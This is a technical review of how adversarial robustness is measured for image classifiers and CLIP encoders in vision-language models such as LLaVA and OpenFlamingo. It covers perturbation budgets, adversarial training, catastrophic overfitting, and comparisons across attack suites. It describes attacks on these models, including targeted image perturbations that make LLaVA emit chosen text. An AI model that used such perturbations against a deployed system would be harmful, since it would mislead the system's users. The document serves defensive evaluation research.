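At an evaluation budget of 2/255, LLaVA did better with encoders trained at 4/255 and OpenFlamingo did better with encoders trained at 2/255, regardless of the training method. An encoder's classification results are therefore a poor guide to the best training budget for a larger system that uses it.

Training with the larger budget also lowers performance on images that have not been attacked. On a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present in a photograph, LLaVA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.5 with the original CLIP, 80.8 with FARE trained at 2/255, and 76.3 with FARE trained at 4/255.

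A weak attack can make the smaller training budget look better than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked a version of OpenFlamingo that used the original CLIP encoder, at 4/255, and gave the resulting images to LLaVA. LLaVA's captioning score on COCO was 115.9 with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 and 108.8 with the one trained at 4/255. Attacking LLaVA directly reversed the order, with scores of 31.0 and 40.9. The transferred images lowered the scores so little that the test mostly measured clean performance, which favors a small training budget.

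The targeted attacks on LLaVA give a similar ranking to the direct attacks. Each model was attacked 150 times, using six target texts with 25 images each. With the original CLIP, every attempt succeeded at both 2/255 and 4/255. At 2/255, none succeeded against any of the four fine-tuned encoders. At 4/255, five attempts (3.3%) succeeded against TeCoA trained at 2/255, three (2.0%) against FARE trained at 2/255, and none against the two encoders trained at 4/255.

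These attacks may sometimes succeed against the encoders trained at 4/255, which Schlarmann and colleagues call completely robust to them, because zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. An attempt also counts as a success only if LLaVA's output contains the exact target text. The much lower captioning scores under direct attack show that an adversary can still degrade LLaVA's answers, whichever of these encoders LLaVA uses.

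### Training at 1/255, testing at up to 4/255

A training budget below the evaluation budget can hurt robust accuracy far more than one above it. The next table shows results for the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, averaged over the same 13 datasets.

| Model | Training budget | Clean | At 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, original weights | 1/255 | 50.3% | 38.2% | 27.1% | 9.8% |
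| TeCoA, retrained | 1/255 | 53.1% | 38.2% | 26.6% | 9.6% |
| FARE | 1/255 | 60.5% | 38.0% | 20.1% | 2.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 48.6% | – | 33.7% | 21.9% |

At 1/255, FARE is as robust as TeCoA and much more accurate on clean images. At 2/255, it is more than six points behind. The FARE model trained at 4/255 has by far the highest robust accuracy at 2/255, but its clean accuracy is 12 points lower than that of the FARE model trained at 1/255. (The paper gives conflicting numbers of epochs for the models trained at 1/255, so the length of training may account for part of the difference.)

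*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* tests more CLIP models trained at 1/255. These models use prompt tuning, which keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains a few additional inputs to its encoders. The paper compares its own method, CLBP, with four earlier ones. CLBP also adjusts the text descriptions to each image and combines the predictions for 32 randomly altered copies of the image. The table shows accuracy on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, under the two APGD attacks.

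| Method | Clean | At 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | 78.00% | 17.32% | 3.98% | 0.34% |
| AdvVLP | 79.18% | 26.40% | 19.13% | 9.26% |
| AdvMaPLe | 78.00% | 26.24% | 19.00% | 9.48% |
| FAP | 80.02% | 30.19% | 22.82% | 12.27% |
| CLBP | 85.04% | 78.60% | 75.20% | 68.93% |

The four earlier methods lose most of their accuracy within the training budget. FAP's accuracy drops by 50 points from clean images to 1/255, but by only 18 more from 1/255 to 4/255. The retrained TeCoA model, averaged over its 13 datasets, drops by 15 points up to 1/255 and by another 29 up to 4/255. Prompt tuning seems to have given FAP little robustness, even at its training budget. The slow decline after 1/255 may mean that few images have boundary distances between 1/255 and 4/255, but an attack that works less well at larger budgets would produce the same pattern.

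CLBP's figures are not evidence that training at 1/255 protects a model at 4/255. On the texture dataset DTD, CLBP's accuracy at 4/255 is 31.86% under the same two attacks. But a PGD attack that averages gradients over four random draws reduced accuracy to 28.72% at only 1/255, apparently on the same model, so the 31.86% must be an overestimate. Measured accuracy also depends on the number of PGD restarts. On Oxford Pets, going from one restart to eight lowered another CLBP model's accuracy at 1/255 from 85.2% to 54.9%.

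### When single-step training collapses

The training budget also determines how strong the attack used in training has to be. FGSM takes a single gradient step, so it needs much less computation than PGD, and it works well for training at small budgets. At larger budgets, a model trained with FGSM can suddenly lose all its robustness to PGD while its accuracy under FGSM rises. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

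In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured the budget at which robust accuracy collapses for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the same budget for training and evaluation. Training with FGSM worked up to 6/255. Starting FGSM from a random point within the perturbation budget extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. In a training run at 8/255 with ordinary FGSM, the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who monitored only FGSM would have thought that robustness had doubled.

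An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose that the margin changes as follows when the image moves in the direction FGSM chooses:

| Distance moved | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The margin falls at first, so the gradient points in this direction. FGSM steps directly to 8/255, where the classifier is correct again, but PGD with steps of 2/255 finds an adversarial example after one step. Training on FGSM images leaves out the points in between, so the model can reduce its loss by making the margin fall and then recover instead of becoming robust.

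At a budget of 2/255, the margin would have to dip and recover within a quarter of the distance available at 8/255, which requires 16 times the curvature for a dip of the same depth. This may explain why single-step training is safer at small budgets.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the loss bends inside the box by comparing its gradient at the clean image with its gradient at a random point in the box. The cosine similarity of the two gradients is 1 if the loss is linear inside the box and close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated. This similarity dropped sharply when the model collapsed. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low similarity, and it prevented the collapse at larger budgets.

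A simpler remedy is to train with slightly smaller perturbations. The next table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. The three single-step runs stopped before any collapse.

| Training attack | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35% |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 45.60% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.48% |

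Reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by nine points, so a training budget below the evaluation budget can work better when the training attack is weak. The random start helps for the same reason, because projection onto the box after a step of 10/255 leaves perturbations typically about 7/255 in size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the randomness itself was unimportant.

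*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also reports the problem for training with one step of an attack other than FGSM, and describes it as overfitting to a weak attack, not to the training images. The limits of 6/255 and 9/255 don't apply to every model, because the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs can also trigger the collapse, according to *Fast is better than free*. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained models on different subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that images with large gradients cause it at smaller step sizes. *Fast is better than free* proposes a safeguard that takes little compute, which is to run PGD on a small batch of training images during training and stop when accuracy suddenly drops.

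Two PGD steps can be enough to train CLIP at 1/255. The original TeCoA weights were trained for ten epochs with two steps, and the retrained ones for two epochs with ten steps, using the same total compute. Their robust accuracies at 2/255 differ by only half a point. FARE may be more sensitive to the number of steps, since the FARE model that looked much more robust under PGD than under AutoAttack at 1/255 was also trained with two. This resembles overfitting to a weak attack, but the choice of training data may also be responsible, and no experiment has separated the two causes.

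### Raising the budget during training

The training budget can change during training. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six ordinary image models, two of them CLIP encoders, on five small datasets. Each model got a randomly initialized output layer, so it had to learn the task and robustness together. With a fixed training budget, the results were often poor, and even at 1/255, clean accuracy was up to 14% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

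The perturbations delayed learning. Without them, accuracy on held-out images rose from the first epoch. With a fixed budget of 4/255, accuracy began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech256 (a set of everyday objects), around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars, and only after epoch 30 on a set of aircraft types. Training lasted 50 epochs, so little time remained for the harder tasks.

Ngnawé and colleagues therefore start without perturbations and increase the budget gradually. Their schedule sets the training budget in epoch t to

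ε(t) = 0 for t < T₁

ε(t) = ε_goal · (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂

ε(t) = ε_goal for t ≥ T₂

with T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. For a final budget of 4/255, the budget in epoch 24 is 4/255 · 12/25, or 1.92/255.

The table compares fixed and scheduled training for a final budget of 4/255, under APGD with ten steps. It also gives what the paper calls expected robustness, the average accuracy over evaluation budgets from 0 to 4/255. If accuracy falls at a steady rate as the budget grows, this average is close to the accuracy at 2/255.

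| Model and dataset | Training budget | Clean | At 4/255 | Average, 0 to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Aircraft | fixed | 7.70% | 4.80% | 6.11% |
| Swin, Aircraft | scheduled | 73.80% | 32.00% | 53.75% |
| Swin, Stanford Dogs | fixed | 61.89% | 26.89% | 44.17% |
| Swin, Stanford Dogs | scheduled | 72.70% | 24.32% | 48.50% |
| CLIP ViT, Stanford Cars | fixed | 4.90% | 3.00% | 3.74% |
| CLIP ViT, Stanford Cars | scheduled | 86.70% | 58.60% | 75.01% |

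The schedule gave a higher average than the fixed budget in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. At 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine of them, as it did on Stanford Dogs. A schedule can therefore improve robust accuracy at 2/255 even when it reduces accuracy at the final training budget. The short attack doesn't explain the gains. In spot checks on the transformer Swin, robust accuracy at 4/255 was lower under the full AutoAttack than under the short attack, by 0.6 to 1.2 points after scheduled training and 1.5 to 2.0 points after fixed training.

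The shape of the schedule matters, as these results for Swin on Stanford Cars show:

| T₁ | T₂ | Clean | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |

Raising the training budget abruptly from 0 to 4/255 in epoch 12 destroyed what the model had learned, and it didn't recover. If the budget reaches 4/255 only at the end, clean accuracy is high, but the model has trained little at the full budget. Raising the budget earlier than the default schedule does, between epochs 5 and 25, increased robust accuracy at 4/255 by 5.4 points and reduced clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

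Ngnawé and colleagues trace the practice of gradually increasing the training budget to the 2018 paper on training with interval bounds. They note that in adversarial training from scratch, earlier studies found that it clearly helped vision transformers but helped ResNets only a little.

The benefit also depends on the pretrained model. When that model was already robust, the schedule still raised clean accuracy but usually lowered robust accuracy at 4/255. For a robust Swin on the aircraft dataset, clean accuracy rose from 74.0% to 77.2%, while robust accuracy fell from 56.5% to 49.9%. TeCoA and FARE fall between these cases. They start from a non-robust encoder, but CLIP's class descriptions already give them a working classifier, so they have no new task to learn before they can become robust. A schedule might therefore help them less than it helped the models with a new output layer.

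## When can two reported robust accuracies be compared?

Robust accuracies reliably rank two models only if they were measured with equally strong attacks, on comparable test images, and at the same perturbation budget in the same units. Even then, the ranking holds only for that budget, because the more robust model at 2/255 can be much less robust than the other at 8/255.

### Curves that cross

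Suppose model A labels 90% of clean images correctly and loses 10 percentage points of accuracy with each additional 1/255 of perturbation budget. Model B labels 72% of clean images correctly and loses 4 points per 1/255.

| Budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Model B | 72% | 68% | 64% | 60% | 56% | 40% |

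Model A leads in robust accuracy by six points at 2/255, and model B leads by 30 points at 8/255. Both rankings are correct, because A classifies more clean images correctly, but the distances from those images to the decision boundary only go up to 9/255, compared with 18/255 for B.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes plotting robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε instead of reporting it at a single budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) warns that the choice of a single budget can heavily bias a ranking of classifiers.

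Such crossings also occur between real models. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) plots these curves for eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05 (12.75/255), TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was more accurate than the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, but at ε = 0.15 it was less accurate.

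Those budgets are far above 2/255, but the paper's other results include crossings at smaller budgets. The next table gives results under the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. The median is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%.

| Model | Clean | Median distance to an adversarial example | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 0.030 (7.7/255) | 48.3% |
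| TRADES | 84.9% | 0.037 (9.4/255) | 56.8% |
| RSE, which averages predictions under random noise | 86.1% | 0.018 (4.6/255) | 23.5% |
| Convex, a network from certified training at 2/255 | 66.3% | 0.016 (4.1/255) | 34.3% |

At ε = 0.017 (4.3/255), RSE's robust accuracy is above 50% and Convex's is below 50%, but at 8/255 Convex's is almost 11 percentage points higher than RSE's. Their accuracy curves therefore cross between these two budgets. The reported accuracies are upper bounds from 2020, and a stronger attack on RSE would move the crossing to a smaller budget.

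The network by Mądry and colleagues is 2.4 points more accurate than TRADES with no perturbation and 8.5 points less accurate at 8/255. If both accuracies fell linearly with perturbation size, they would be equal at about 1.8/255. The results at 8/255 therefore give almost no indication of which network is more robust at 2/255.

### Computing a whole curve

An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, such as FAB, gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε in one run, because the user can count the images whose smallest perturbation exceeds each ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that robustness evaluations should be based on this curve, and uses ensembles of such attacks. For attacks with a fixed budget, Dong, Fu and colleagues ran a binary search on ε for every image. Five halvings narrow a range of 8/255 to 0.25/255.

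A few points on the curve of robust accuracy against ε are often enough, and a suite like AutoAttack can provide them with a moderate amount of compute. An image that the attack breaks at 1/255 also counts as broken at 2/255, so only the remaining images need another run at the larger budget. This also prevents measured robust accuracy from rising with ε, which happens in some published results.

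For large models and datasets, the full curve still takes a great deal of computation, as *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* acknowledges. Some researchers condense the curve into one number, like the expected robustness that Ngnawé and colleagues average over budgets from 0 to 4/255. If r is an image's boundary distance, with r = 0 for a misclassified image, the average robust accuracy from 0 to a largest budget E is

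average over images of min(r, E) / E

Which model has the higher average robust accuracy depends on E, the largest budget in the range. From 0 to 4/255, model A averages 70% and model B 64%. From 0 to 8/255, A averages 50% and B 56%. An average uses more information than the accuracy at a single budget, but it still requires choosing a range.

### The same number in different units

Most image classifiers first subtract a mean from every pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. For ImageNet, the standard deviation is about 0.225 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. If the attack code applies ε = 2/255 after this division, the actual change to the image is at most 0.225 · 2/255, or about 0.45/255.

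This mistake can make a model look almost twice as robust. The TeCoA model that Dong, Zhang and colleagues trained at 1/255 had a robust accuracy of 25.4% at 2/255. Linear interpolation between its clean accuracy and its accuracy at 1/255 gives an estimate of about 46% at 0.45/255.

Different ways of writing a budget cause smaller errors. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65/255, not 8/255. The CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues lost an average of 5.2 points of robust accuracy per 1/255, so this difference alone would change its result by almost two points. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* lists the budgets in the column headings of its AutoAttack results as 1, 2 and 4, and readers need the caption to see that these are multiples of 1/255.

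### Does 2/255 allow more on a larger image?

The farthest corner of the box is an L2 distance of ε√d from the original image, where d is the number of pixel values. For a fixed ε, this distance grows with resolution.

| Image | Values (d) | Budget | L2 distance to the farthest corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 pixels (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| 32 by 32 pixels (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
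| 224 by 224 pixels (CLIP) | 150,528 | 2/255 | 3.04 |

By this measure, 2/255 on a CLIP input image is a larger budget than 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. But a longer L2 distance doesn't by itself make an attack stronger. Suppose someone enlarges a 32-by-32 image by replacing each pixel with a 7-by-7 block of identical pixels, and the classifier begins by averaging each block. In the linear example, the 49 weights in a block then add up to the original weight, so g and the largest possible drop in the margin, ε·g, stay the same. The enlargement helps the adversary only if the classifier responds to detail inside the blocks.

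Dong, Fu and colleagues divide L2 distances by √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, when they compare models with different input sizes. The corners of an L∞ ball of radius ε are then at a distance of ε from its center at any resolution.

Papers that report robust accuracy on small images at the same budget, such as "CIFAR-10 at 2/255", can also differ in whether they attack the images before or after enlarging them. CLIP needs 224-pixel inputs, so anyone who tests it on CIFAR-10 has to enlarge the images. An attack can change 3,072 values in the original image but 150,528 in the enlarged one. If enlarging only repeats pixels, an attack on the enlarged image can make every change that an attack on the original can, so robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall when the attack comes after enlargement.

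### Rounding to whole pixel values

Saving an attacked image as an 8-bit file rounds each pixel value, changing it by up to 0.5/255. That is a sixteenth of an 8/255 budget but a quarter of a 2/255 budget.

Adversarial images close to the decision boundary are the most likely to be classified correctly again once their pixel values are rounded. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding can undo an iterative attack in this way, but makes almost no difference when the perturbation is large. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, which is about 25 pixel levels.

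At 2/255, the effect of rounding depends on how the attack uses its budget. In the linear example with 3,072 equal weights, random rounding errors mostly cancel and typically shift the margin by only 0.0001, compared with 0.039 for the full attack. But the errors can also add up. If the boundary distance is 1.4/255, the smallest successful perturbation moves every value by 1.4 steps. Rounding reduces each move to one step, so the classifier is correct again. An attack that moves every value by the full two steps still succeeds, because rounding doesn't change whole steps.

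A test of attacks on saved files should therefore use the whole budget, even if a smaller perturbation already changes the label. It can also choose whether to round each value up or down. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to make this choice, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again.

The 2016 paper counts an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding to whole steps. Its results aren't directly comparable with those from attacks that can use fractions of a step, because restricting the adversary to whole steps can only raise the measured accuracy or leave it the same. Rounding also exposes the unit error described above, because a perturbation of at most 0.45/255 on an image from an 8-bit file disappears when the result is rounded.

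### How much depends on the choice of test images?

If a model classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly under attack, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 46% on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.58 percentage points, and the usual 95% confidence interval is about ±3.1 points. On 10,000 images, the interval shrinks to about ±1.0 point.

Many published differences are smaller than that. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a CLIP model with a robust image encoder on ImageNet at 2/255. Robust accuracy was 47.6% with the original text encoder and 46.0% with one trained to resist small changes to the text. If each figure came from its own sample of 1,000 images, the interval for the difference would be 1.6 ± 4.4 points, and chance could easily explain which text encoder scored higher.

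Testing both models on the same images usually gives a much tighter comparison, because an image that is easy or hard for both doesn't affect the difference. Let b be the number of images on which only the first model withstands the attack, and c the number on which only the second does. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The table applies this to invented counts that all give a difference of 1.6 points on 1,000 images.

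| Test images | Only the first model correct | Only the second model correct | Difference with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | – | – | 1.6 ± 4.4 points |
| Same images | 108 | 92 | 1.6 ± 2.8 points |
| Same images | 28 | 12 | 1.6 ± 1.2 points |

Only the last case is good evidence that the first model is more robust on images of this kind. The two CLIP models share an image encoder, so they probably agree on most images, and a small difference between them could well be real. Testing whether it is requires both models' results for each image, not just the two percentages.

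None of these intervals accounts for error from the attack. Testing with a weak attack on 10,000 images gives a narrow interval around a robust accuracy that is too high.

### One name for several attack suites

Researchers use the name AutoAttack for different sets of attacks, including some that match none of the official versions. *ATAC* uses the plus version, which has six attacks. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* uses only two, APGD on cross-entropy and untargeted APGD on the DLR loss, and cites two earlier papers for this choice. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also use two, but their second is the targeted version of APGD. They call these the first two attacks of AutoAttack, which is accurate for the standard version.

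Untargeted and targeted APGD can give very different robust accuracies for the same model. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, one MMA-trained model's robust accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher under untargeted APGD on the DLR loss than under targeted APGD.

Some comparisons between different suites are possible, because adding attacks can't raise a robust accuracy. Suppose model A has 45% under the standard version, and model B has 42% under the first two attacks of that version. The other two attacks can't raise B's figure, so A stays ahead under the standard version, apart from sampling error and random starts. If A's 45% came from the first two attacks and B's 42% from the standard version, either model could be ahead under the standard version. This reasoning doesn't work for comparing the two pairs of attacks with each other, because neither pair contains the other.

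The figures must also belong to the same model. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, the caption of the AutoAttack results describes models trained on 16 images per class, but their clean accuracies match those of the paper's ImageNet-trained models to the second decimal. For example, AdvVP's clean accuracy on Oxford Pets is 78.00% in the AutoAttack results and for the ImageNet-trained model, but 56.40% for the model trained on 16 images per class.

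AdvVP's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 is 17.32%. This figure should probably be compared with the ImageNet-trained model's 22.95% under ten-step PGD, which would make AutoAttack the stronger attack by more than five points. A reader who relies on the caption would instead compare it with the 16-image model's 16.43% under 100-step PGD and conclude that AutoAttack was the weaker attack.

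### Is 8/255 a realistic budget?

Two robust accuracies measured in exactly the same way may still share a poorly chosen budget. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, call AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because simple detectors recognize almost all of the images it perturbs. They also argue that results on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, don't carry over to higher resolutions.

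Their detector computes the Fourier transform of an image, which describes it as a sum of regular wave patterns, and passes the strength of each pattern to an ordinary classifier such as a random forest. A second version applies the same method to the network's internal features. Lorenz and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the label and escapes detection:

success under detection = attack success rate × share of attacked images the detector misses

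The table shows this rate for the version that takes only the image as input, with a random forest. The target networks had no adversarial training, and without the detector each of these attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | ImageNet, 128 by 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 11.0% | 0.7% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 11.7% | 2.7% |
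| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 51.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 42.7% | 48.3% | 41.3% |

The success rate ignores false alarms, so a detector that flags every image would reduce it to zero. If the AutoAttack tests contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector's F1 scores imply that it flagged about 8% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and a third on ImageNet. The version that uses internal features is more convincing because, on ImageNet, AutoAttack's success rate was 0.3% at both resolutions and the detector flagged at most a few percent of clean images.

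These results show that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect when the attack isn't designed to evade detection, but they are weaker evidence that the budget of 8/255 is the cause. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that works, which is tiny for a network without adversarial training. AutoAttack's APGD and Square Attack usually use most of the budget, even when a smaller perturbation would work. An adversary with a budget of 8/255 can also use the small perturbations that the detector missed. However, Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test with smaller budgets and report that other attacks still did better under detection, even when they chose the best ε for AutoAttack.

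The main reply to the criticism is that AutoAttack tests the worst case rather than modeling a typical attacker, so it doesn't matter whether the image it returns would go unnoticed. If the defense includes a detector, the attack has to target the detector and the classifier together, as the Avoid attack on ATAC does. Dong, Fu and colleagues describe an arms race in which new attacks soon evade each defense, and the attacks in one paper they cite bypassed ten detection methods.

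This reply justifies the testing method but not the choice of budget. Lorenz and colleagues worry that a benchmark whose attack is too strong may hold back defenses that would be useful in practice. The crossing curves support part of that concern, since a benchmark at 8/255 would rank model B first and discourage work on model A, even for uses where changes above 2/255 are implausible. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* finds that suitable budgets depend on the data, which is a reason to report results at several budgets.

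### What a report should state

Readers can check most of these conditions themselves if a paper states:

- which weights it tested, with their training data and training budget, and whether the attack targeted the complete system;
- the norm and ε on the scale from 0 to 1, and whether the attack came before or after resizing and rounding;
- every attack in the suite, with its loss, targets, iterations and restarts, and the version of the code;
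- the number of test images and how the researchers chose them, with clean accuracy on the same images;
- robust accuracy at several budgets, including some below and above the training budget;
- the result for each image in a separate file, so that others can make paired comparisons.
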